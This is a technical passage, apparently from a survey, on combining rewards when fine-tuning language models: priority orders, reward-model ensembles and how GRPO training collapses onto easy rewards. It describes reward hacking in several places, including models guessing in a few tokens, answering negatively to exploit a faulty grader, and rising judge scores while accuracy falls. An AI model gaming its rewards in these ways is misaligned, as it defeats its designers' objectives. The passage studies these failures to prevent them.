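Leng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. With Qwen3-4B, removing the gated rewards raised GDPO's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3, so neither keeping nor dropping them suited every task. Both versions of CONCUR scored higher on average than seven other methods and GDPO without the gated rewards.

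### Choosing a teacher by priority

Jang and colleagues use the priority order to choose a teacher instead of a reward. Their method, LMOPD, first trains several specialist teachers from the same model, each on its own reward. A student model then writes responses, and training moves the student's probabilities at each token towards those of one teacher.

LMOPD chooses the specialist by checking the student's response against the scores in order of priority. A pass/fail score is deficient if the response fails, and a continuous score is deficient if it is below the average for that prompt. The specialist for the first deficient score becomes the teacher. A short, wrong answer therefore goes to the correctness specialist, and the conciseness specialist gets only responses that pass every earlier check. If no score is deficient, the student is its own teacher.

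A specialist in conciseness may still push the student away from correct reasoning. For each possible next token, LMOPD calculates how much a specialist would raise or lower the student's log-probability, and subtracts the average change. Call the chosen specialist's list of changes *d* and that of a higher-priority specialist *c*. If their inner product *d*·*c* is negative, they conflict, and LMOPD replaces *d* with

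*d* − (*d*·*c* / ‖*c*‖²)*c*

With three possible tokens, let *d* = (2, −1, −1) and *c* = (−1, 1, 0). Their inner product is −3 and ‖*c*‖² is 2, so the new list is (0.5, 0.5, −1). It no longer opposes *c*, but it still lowers the third token.

The first experiment used one specialist for correctness and reasoning, and another for conciseness:

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
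|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Specialist in correctness and reasoning | 74.4% | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Specialist in conciseness | 71.1% | 0.708 | 0.813 |
| Averaged parameters, 2:1 for correctness | 73.5% | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| LMOPD | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |

Jang and colleagues report that LMOPD retained 103% of the specialist's gain in accuracy and 47% of the gain in conciseness. These percentages make small differences look large, since the gain in accuracy was only 3.3 points. The specialist in correctness and reasoning alone achieved 39% of the conciseness gain, so the second teacher added little. Two more training runs of LMOPD reached accuracies of 74.1% and 75.1%, a difference about as large as LMOPD's lead over the gate.

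With four specialists and five scores, LMOPD reached 74.8% accuracy. Choosing teachers at random made the model less accurate than it was at the start. Choosing them by priority without removing conflicts retained 54% of the best specialist's gain, while the full method retained 91%. These results come from single training runs. In the experiment with two specialists, LMOPD hardly ever had a conflict to remove.

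Strict priority can leave lower-priority scores with too little training. If a response has an independent 50% chance of passing each check, only 1 in 32 responses passes the first four and fails the fifth. With four specialists, LMOPD ended slightly below the starting model on verification and efficiency, the third and fourth priorities. It also requires training the specialists first, and each took 300 steps, as many as the whole GDPO run.

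### A reward that drops when a proposal improves

A reward can carry the name "lexicographic" without following a priority order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small Qwen3 model to write research proposals, which an AI judge marks on nine pass/fail items. Five are primary, including feasibility and method, and four are secondary, including writing and length. By the printed formula, the reward is

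- the number of primary items met, if that number is at least 4;
- the number of all items met, otherwise.

A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary items scores 7. If it then meets a fourth primary item, its reward drops to 4. The next table assumes that a proposal meets all the secondary items:

| Primary items met | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
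| 5 × primary + secondary | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 |

A perfect proposal scores 5, which is lower than the score of a proposal that fails two primary items. The explanation beside the formula describes the same switch and presents it as a way to keep secondary items from diluting the signal, although the training code may differ. The last row fixes this simply by giving each primary item a weight of 5. One primary item then outweighs all four secondary items combined, so a weighted sum gives the primary items strict priority.

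We can't tell from the test results whether the drop affected training. After one round of feedback, the trained model's proposals met an average of 3.2 primary items, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. The formula would encourage an average near three, but the remaining items may also be hard to meet. *EvoIdeator* attributes the model's weak results on length and innovation to the strict priority of the primary items. That explanation is doubtful for first drafts, because the formula counts a secondary item as much as a primary one when a draft meets fewer than four primary items. At most about 9% of first drafts could have met four, since only 6% met the item on defining the problem and 3% met the item on risk.

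### The case against refusing every trade

The main objection to strict priority is that it rules out even a tiny loss on the first score in exchange for a large gain on the second. If B's safety were only 0.001 above A's, a safety-first order would still rank B higher, at a loss of 30 points of correctness. A gap that small could easily be measurement error, in which case correctness would be lost with no gain in safety.

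Defenders reply that the rule is meant to prevent trade-offs. Jang and colleagues argue that good presentation can't redeem a wrong solution. Similarly, a short program is useless if it fails its tests. This reply is convincing when the first score marks a hard requirement. It doesn't justify pursuing the last 0.001 of a graded safety score, because a response usually only needs to be safe enough. In that case, we can set a threshold for safety and use the other scores to choose among the candidates that meet it. Other merits still can't make up for falling below the threshold, so if it is set at 0.8, a response scoring 0.799 loses to one scoring 0.800 however much better it is otherwise.

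Strict priority also makes the ranking depend heavily on the first score being right, since a lower-priority score can't correct its errors. If a safety model overrates refusals, H ranks first under strict priority despite answering nothing. A threshold removes the benefit of inflating the safety score beyond 0.80, but an unsafe response whose score is inflated to 0.80 can still win on correctness. Designers therefore need to consider both a score's importance and its reliability before putting it first.

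## Does using the lowest score protect against a faulty reward model?

Using the lowest score protects against an error that at least one reward model avoids, but not against an error that all of them make. The models must also estimate the same quality, as the members of an ensemble do, because a low score for brevity, for example, is not evidence that the correctness score is too high.

### Three rules for an ensemble

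Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ that *k* reward models give to one response:

- mean: (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ)/*k*;
- worst case: the lowest of *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ;
- uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily the rule penalises disagreement.

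Suppose a response has a true reward of 1, and five models score it correctly except for the errors listed:

| Error | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One model overrates it by 10 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| One model underrates it by 10 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| All five overrate it by 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If one of the five models overrates the response by 10, the mean rises by 2 and the minimum stays the same, but if one underrates it by 10, the mean falls by 2 and the minimum falls by 10. The uncertainty-weighted rule penalises the response for both errors. In the second row it scores the response lower than any of the five models did, and in the last row none of the rules helps.

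Coste and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. The minimum then can't exceed the response's true reward. But it may still be too low for a better response, so a worse response can score higher.

The minimum is also a noisier estimate than the mean. If five models make independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the minimum 0.67. The mean is therefore more reliable when errors are small and independent, but the minimum is more reliable when a few models make large overestimates.

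### Early results with a stand-in for the true reward

Because human judgements are expensive, Coste and colleagues treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the source of true rewards. They used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. Each ensemble combined five of these smaller models, which started with different random weights in their final layers and saw the same data in different orders. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

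They first chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, using reward models with 44 million parameters. Ensembles raised the true reward by up to about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. As the number of responses grew, the true reward never started to fall under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did fall under the mean when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

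With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the two cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 for drifting from the starting model was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final true reward.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that some members overrated. Adding a fourth member improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

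These results probably make ensembles look better than they are in practice. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any style of writing, but human errors often do. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) notes that tired or confused annotators may judge by length, bullet points or politeness. Every member of an ensemble can learn the same preference from their labels.

### Members that make the same mistakes

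*Helping or Herding?* studied this problem with human preference data. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

The 25 largest models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 new summaries, they made the same choice only 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 26% of the time if they didn't. Models with similar accuracy on familiar data can therefore make different errors on new responses, and their errors vary more when their pretraining differs.

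The next table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward models | Rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | None | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five, same pretraining | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, same pretraining | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five, different pretraining | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
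| Five, different pretraining | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, but the minimum did worse than the mean in every comparison here except for summaries judged by the smallest models, where it did slightly better. Those models' scores may vary more.

Pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the policy drifts much further. With the smallest reward models, halving the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 had these effects on the larger model's estimate of reward for assistant answers:

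| Reward models | Rule | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | None | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five, same pretraining | Mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five, same pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Five, different pretraining | Mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five, different pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Varying the pretraining seed prevented most of the fall. A more cautious rule helped a little when the ensemble members shared their pretraining, but made things worse when they didn't.

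Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. As training for helpfulness continued, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so a cautious rule had little disagreement to penalise. *Helping or Herding?* argues that this happens because members disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses look unlike the training data.

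A simple calculation shows why adding members can't solve this. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the mean has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6. Even an unlimited number can't reduce it below 0.5, the variance two independent models would achieve. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that correlated judges add less information than their number of votes suggests. It also separates two kinds of shared error. If all the judges overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount, the choice between those responses doesn't change, but if they overrate only some responses, such as long ones, an optimiser can still exploit the error after averaging.

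*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements in the training reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close on the starting model's responses. This explains why averaging reward models helps, but averaging brings the training reward closer to the true reward only by cancelling errors that differ between the models.

Using unrelated models doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy whose reward was the average verdict of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell while the average verdict kept improving. The Qwen evaluator was the policy itself. The experiment also averaged the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether using the lowest score would have prevented the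 fall in accuracy.

### Averaging the models instead of their scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response. Ramé and colleagues avoid this by combining the models into one weight-averaged reward model (WARM). They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts. They then average each parameter across the models and use only the resulting model.

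Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks usually produces a network that works badly, because the same parameter can play a different role in each. It works here because the shared pretraining keeps the models similar. In tests, averaging the parameters of two reward models produced a model at least as accurate as the two were on average. But WARM can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, and those models formed the most varied ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*.

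WARM also reduces the influence of quirks that only a few fine-tuning runs pick up, such as memorised labelling errors, more than an ordinary ensemble does. Suppose each run has a probability *p* of learning to use some feature of the text. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that averaging the scores of many models gives the feature a weight of *p*, while averaging their parameters, as WARM does, gives it *p*². With WARM, a feature learned in 90% of runs therefore counts about 20 times as much as one learned in 20% of runs, compared with 4.5 times in an ordinary ensemble. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, WARM reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

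But if every run learns to prefer long answers, that preference has *p* = 1 and keeps its full weight. WARM therefore protects no better than an ordinary ensemble against errors that all its members share.

In reinforcement learning for summarization, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The same AI labeller produced the training labels and judged the comparisons, so they couldn't reveal mistakes in its preferences. Scores from a separate, larger reward model showed that WARM delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed it further but didn't improve the best result. To limit cost, Ramé and colleagues compared WARM only with ordinary ensembles of two models.

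*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) also saves computation, by using one reward model with a shared body and three final layers that each give a score. The policy trains on the lowest score. A larger reward model scored the trained policy's responses about as highly as those from a policy trained with three separate reward models. However, the three scores depend on the same internal representation of the text, which leaves less room for their errors to differ.

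### One parameter from the mean to the minimum

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one expression. They treat the true reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution *p* over its possible values. For an ensemble, *p* gives each member's score the same probability. The derivation goes as follows:

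1. Imagine an adversary who replaces *p* with another distribution *q* in order to lower the average reward.
2. The adversary pays a price of β times the distance between *q* and *p*, measured in nats. A small β makes large changes cheap.
3. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward *r* by exp(−*r*/β) and rescale, so that low rewards become more likely.
4. The average reward under this *q*, plus the price, equals

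 *R*(β) = −β log(average of exp(−*r*/β) under *p*)

When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change the probabilities, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If *p* is a normal distribution, the expression equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

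The next table shows two cases, again with five models. In one, four models score a response at 1 and one scores it at 11. In the other, four score it at 11 and one scores it at 1.

| β | One high score: exact | One high score: bell-curve formula | Four high scores: exact | Four high scores: bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (mean) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 100 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
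| 10 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 8.05 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 1.22 | −5.00 | 2.61 | 1.00 |
| Near 0 (minimum) | 1.00 | No lower limit | 1.00 | No lower limit |

At β = 1, a single low score pulls the result down from 9 to 2.61, even though the other four scores agree. That is sensible if the low score reflects a real fault in the response. The bell-curve formula works well when β is large, but at β = 1 it gives −5 for a response that no model scored below 1. Hahami and colleagues point out the same flaw with an ensemble of ten. They still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact expression is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. The formula has a similar weakness, since they calculate that the variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

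Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the weight of the drift penalty in training, which would leave one fewer setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two needn't be equal, since the penalty weight controls how far the policy may move and β controls how much to distrust the reward models. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that this choice works better in training than tuning λ by hand.

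The expression also depends entirely on the distribution *p*. If all five models wrongly score a response at 11, the expression equals 11 for every value of β.

### Caution without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, but the policy it trains still implies a reward for each response, which depends on how much more likely the response has become than it was under the starting model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the worst-case rule to these implied rewards. Their method is called PEPO:

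1. Split the comparisons into separate subsets, and train one policy on each with a slightly cautious version of DPO.
2. Correct the implied rewards so that all the policies have a common zero point for each prompt.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy gives it after the correction.

Suppose the correction changes nothing, and two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The lowest probabilities for the three responses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33 when rescaled to sum to 1. The first response was the most likely under the first policy, but it becomes the least likely because its probability under the second policy is only 0.1.

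Calculating these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible response, which is impossible, so PEPO draws a response from one policy and decides whether to accept it. The chance of acceptance is the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to the response, divided by the probability assigned by the policy that produced it. If PEPO rejects the response, it draws another, so generation takes longer when the policies disagree. A faster version compares the policies one token at a time.

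Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs data covering only the good policy it is compared with, whereas ordinary DPO needs data covering every possible policy. The proof applies when prompts and responses are few enough to list in a table. Its error bound grows with the number of possible responses, so it guarantees little for a language model, which can write a huge number of them. The main experiments also used the token-by-token version, which only approximates the rule in the proof.

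The experimental results are nevertheless encouraging. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off when it used enough policies. PEPO's best win rate was 76.1% for Llama 8B and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. Two policies were enough for the 7B models and three for Llama. Adding more made the 7B models worse, because each policy then learned from less data.

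Separate subsets help the policies to make different random errors. If annotators favour long answers throughout the dataset, however, every subset contains that bias.

### Why the argument fails for different qualities

Disagreement between scores is a sign of error only if they measure the same quality. When a response scores 0.90 for correctness and 0.70 for brevity, both scores can be right.

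Using the lowest score across qualities offers little protection against a faulty reward model. Response F is completely wrong, so its lowest score is 0, for correctness. It scores 0.70 for safety and 0.66 for brevity. If a faulty checker gives it 0.90 for correctness, its lowest score becomes 0.66, which puts it ahead of B. The safety and brevity scores can't reveal the error because neither measures correctness, but a second correctness checker could.

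Taking the lowest score also requires a common scale, even within an ensemble, because each model can have its own zero point. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) normalizes each possible true reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under a reference policy before finding the worst case.

For different qualities, choosing a common scale is a value judgement. These are the lowest scores of the five invented candidates:

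| Candidate | Correctness in points (0 to 100) | Correctness as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (brevity) | 0.70 (brevity) |
| B | 0.90 (safety) | 0.60 (correctness) |
| C | 0.20 (brevity) | 0.20 (brevity) |
| D | 0.30 (safety) | 0.30 (safety) |
| E | 0.85 (brevity) | 0.55 (correctness) |

When correctness is in points, it is never the lowest score, so B would still win if its correctness fell from 60 to 1. Writing correctness as a fraction makes it count and changes the winner to A, but assumes that a correctness of 0.60 is worse than a brevity of 0.70. Standardising the scores also makes A the winner, but the scale then varies with the group. The sum of log-sigmoid scores acts as a soft minimum when scores are well above their reference levels, and it depends on where the designers set those levels.

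Judging a candidate by its weakest quality can still make sense, for instance if a response is useless unless it is both correct and safe. But this is a decision about which qualities matter, and it assumes every score is accurate. A developer who also doubts the scores can build an ensemble for each quality, take a cautious estimate from each ensemble, and then combine the estimates. The minimum of correctness and brevity may behave differently as a training reward, because training changes the responses.

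## What happens when training pushes on a combined reward?

Training on a combined reward can push a policy towards whichever score is easiest to earn, even when every score is accurate. Li and colleagues prove this in a simplified model of GRPO. Their proof covers every symmetric rule (one whose result doesn't change when the scores swap places) that gives credit for a single success. In most of their experiments with a brevity reward, Qwen models stopped reasoning and guessed. Using the minimum of correctness and brevity as the reward didn't prevent this, although the proof doesn't cover that rule.

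### One hard reward and one easy one

The model has one prompt and two pass/fail rewards, such as correctness and brevity. The policy chooses among three actions. The useless action earns nothing, the easy action always earns brevity, and the hard action aims for correctness. Two numbers set the chances of success:

- η is the chance of earning both rewards, which is the same for the easy and the hard action;
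- ρ is the chance that the hard action earns correctness when it doesn't earn both.

The figures in brackets are for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

| Action | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | η (0.10) | 0 | 1 − η (0.90) | 0 |
| Hard | η (0.10) | (1 − η)ρ (0.81) | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) (0.09) |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *f*(1, 0) be the combined reward for a response that is correct but long, *f*(0, 1) the reward for one that is short but wrong, and so on. The easy action's lead over the hard one follows in three steps:

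1. Both actions earn *f*(1, 1) with probability η, so this part cancels.
2. The rest of the time, the easy action earns *f*(0, 1). The hard action earns *f*(1, 0) with probability ρ and *f*(0, 0) otherwise.
3. Under a symmetric rule, *f*(0, 1) equals *f*(1, 0). The difference in average reward, easy minus hard, is therefore

 (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(*f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0))

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the reward for one success is higher than the reward for none. With the plain sum and the figures above, the easy action earns an average reward of 1.10 and the hard action earns 1.01.

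Li and colleagues show that under GRPO the probability of the easy action approaches 1 from any starting policy, including one that strongly favours the hard action. The easy action's higher average reward isn't enough to prove this, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. However, a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the others stay the same, so the easy action also has the higher average advantage. The proof also covers Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

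The theorem describes the average update and omits sampling noise, the cap on each update and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. It also gives no guarantee about speed. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a policy that starts with 1% probability on the easy action and 19% on the hard one needs about a million updates before the easy action reaches 99%.

The theorem does not cover methods that standardise each score separately, such as MO-GRPO. In the same model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO ended on the easy action when η was 0.1 but stayed on the hard action when η was 0.2. GRPO ended on the easy action for both values of η.

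### When is the easy action the wrong one?

Suppose the true objective gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the two actions are worth

- easy: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.19;
- hard: 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.83.

Li and colleagues start from a policy that takes the useless action 50% of the time, the easy action 5% and the hard action 45%, which gives a true reward of 0.38. Training with GRPO on the plain sum of the rewards first makes the hard action more common, and the true reward rises. Then the easy action comes to dominate, and the true reward falls to 0.19, although 0.83 was achievable.

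For true weights *w*_P on the primary reward (correctness) and *w*_A on the auxiliary reward (brevity), the hard action is better by

(1 − η)(ρ*w*_P − *w*_A)

Choosing the easy action is therefore a failure only if ρ*w*_P is greater than *w*_A. If the designers care equally about correctness and brevity, the easy action is better, and training has done what they wanted. On a problem so hard that an attempt at a correct answer rarely succeeds, such as when ρ is 0.05, the easy action is better even with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity.

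GRPO works correctly in this model, since it finds the action with the highest average combined reward. The failure comes from using a symmetric rule for an asymmetric objective.

### Short guesses and negative answers

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The primary reward was 1 if the final answer was correct. They combined it with one of two auxiliary rewards:

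- brevity, which was 1 if the response had fewer than 200 tokens;
- a negative answer, which was 1 if the final answer was below zero. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward imitates a faulty grader.

The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems that a model solved within four attempts. The last row shows results for the paper's method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which counts the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct.

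| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
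| Each score standardised (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Distance from the Pareto front | 0.151 | 0.032 | 0.203 | 0.040 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the 4B model's average response shrank to nine tokens under every rule except TAG. When given the problem of finding the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, the 1.7B model trained on correctness alone worked through it in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4, while the one trained on the sum of the rewards answered 1 in eight tokens. With the other auxiliary reward, models trained on the sum gave negative answers to nearly every problem.

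The collapsed 4B model still solved more problems than the untrained one (0.220 compared with 0.076). The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off before they reached an answer. If reward hacking means ending below the starting model, most of the runs that rewarded negative answers count as reward hacking, but the 4B brevity runs don't.

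Two rows show results for adaptations rather than the original methods. The method in the constraint row, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, requires at least half of all responses to earn the auxiliary reward. When that reward is for negative answers, a policy can meet the requirement only by getting about 45% of the problems wrong. The method in the Pareto row, adapted from one that Ba and colleagues designed for image generators, penalises each response by its squared distance from the group's Pareto front. In a group where no response is both correct and short, the correct long responses and the wrong short ones all lie on the front and earn the same reward. This adaptation also leaves out the GPT-4o check, which gave the original much of its protection.

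Li and colleagues tried three further variations and reported how often a single attempt was correct. In the variation with the brevity reward, the 4B model trained on correctness alone reached 50.3%.

- The sum of log-sigmoid scores reached 20.0%. With pass/fail rewards, this sum is only a rescaled version of the plain sum, and GRPO's standardising removes the rescaling. The result therefore doesn't apply to graded scores.
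- Rubric Dropout, which ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups, reached 20.3%.
- The plain sum with a drift penalty reached 20.3% when the penalty's weight was 0.01. With a weight of 1, the model hardly learned anything and reached 5.4%, compared with 4.9% before training. They report no weights in between.

### Other tasks and models

The pattern also appeared in programming. When trained on correctness alone, the 4B model had a pass@4 of 0.593 on 185 held-out problems. Summing correctness with a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds lowered this to 0.350. Using a 3-millisecond limit instead, which no correct program met, lowered it to 0.108. With TAG, pass@4 was 0.595 with the 60-millisecond limit and 0.585 with the 3-millisecond limit. But the sum did almost as well as TAG at producing programs that were both correct and faster than a human-written solution.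 With the 60-millisecond limit, 20.1% of its programs met both conditions, compared with 21.5% for TAG and 16.4% for correctness alone.

Two Llama models collapsed under every symmetric or constrained rule when the auxiliary reward was for negative answers. The results were less uniform when it was for brevity, this time with a limit of 128 tokens. The 8B Llama trained on the sum or the minimum learned to reason within the limit, with an accuracy between 55% and 62%, compared with 62.7% for TAG and 76.6% for training on correctness alone. A symmetric rule therefore doesn't always lead to guessing, even when nearly all responses become short.

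The collapse can come late in training. When a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was trained on the sum of a correctness reward and an auxiliary reward for negative answers, its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%. Correctness-only training ended at 70.8%. A developer who had stopped the test early would have concluded that the summed reward was safe.

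### Why small weights and the minimum also failed

The theorem explains why the sum failed, but small weights and the minimum failed for different reasons. The next table shows the difference by scoring the trained models on each rule's own measure. The scores are averages over the held-out problems for the 4B model with the brevity reward.

| Measure | Model trained on that measure | Model trained on correctness alone | Model trained with TAG |
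|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two rewards | 1.21 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The model trained on the sum has the highest sum, so training succeeded for that rule. The other two models each scored worse on the measure they were trained on than a model trained differently. In those runs, training failed to reach a policy that was better by that measure.

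GRPO can cancel the effect of a small weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, none solve the problem and two are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short responses get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Standardising turns these rewards into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages.

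Suppose one of the long responses is correct and earns 0.9. Its advantage is +2.62, while the short wrong responses get −0.13 and the long wrong ones −0.47. The small weight on brevity keeps it secondary here because the group contains a correct answer. But on problems the policy rarely solves, training pushes towards short answers as hard as if brevity were the only reward.

Li and colleagues modeled a case where no response can earn both rewards and calculated how large the brevity weight can be. At ρ = 0.7, the policy still learns the hard action if the weight on brevity is up to 0.88 times the weight on correctness. At ρ = 0.3, the limit on this ratio is 0.21 for a policy that starts with mostly hard actions. For one that starts with mostly easy actions, even 0.001 is too high. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, so one weight has to work for all of them.

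The 1.7B model showed the same weakness. Every weight between 0.1 and 0.5 on negative answers eventually led to almost 100% negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this result. On the 4B model, a weight of 0.1 was safe for negative answers but not for brevity.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight should stay small. In the three-action model, it learns the hard action whenever the ratio of the weights is below ρ. But Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights. Their results are evidence against using small weights with GRPO's division, but don't show whether small weights would work without it.

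The theorem doesn't cover the minimum because the minimum gives no reward for a single success. *f*(1, 0) and *f*(0, 0) are both 0, so the gap between the easy and the hard action is zero. This removes the incentive to choose the easy action but gives no incentive to choose the hard one. A correct answer in 300 tokens earns the same as a wrong one, so the policy isn't rewarded for learning to solve a problem until it can also do so briefly. Multiplying two pass/fail scores gives the same rewards, so it has the same weakness.

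Guessing was the quickest way to raise the minimum. The untrained 4B model gave a correct answer in under 200 tokens only 0.3% of the time, while the guesses at the end of training were right 20.5% of the time. Once the policy stopped writing out its reasoning, training had no worked solutions left to shorten.

This state seems hard to leave, judging by the constrained runs. After the average passed its target, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the rest of the run rewarded only correctness. The 4B model was still giving nine-token guesses at the end. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and the policy had almost stopped writing solutions.

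### How Trust-Anchored Gating works

TAG chooses one reward as the anchor and gives no credit for the others unless a response earns the anchor. To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues measure how far each reward moves the policy when it is the only reward:

1. Make a copy of the starting model for each reward, and train each copy on that reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Let each copy answer 256 held-out prompts. For every token, take the logarithm of the probability under the trained copy and subtract the logarithm of the probability under the starting model.
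3. Average these differences over all tokens. The reward with the smallest average becomes the anchor.
4. Discard the copies and train the starting model on the combined reward.

This test is based on the idea that shortcuts tend to be rare in the starting model's responses, so a policy that adopts one has to move far from that model. On the 4B model, the average was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness in one pair of runs, and 1.46 for negative answers and 0.52 for correctness in the other. The test selected correctness in every setting tried.

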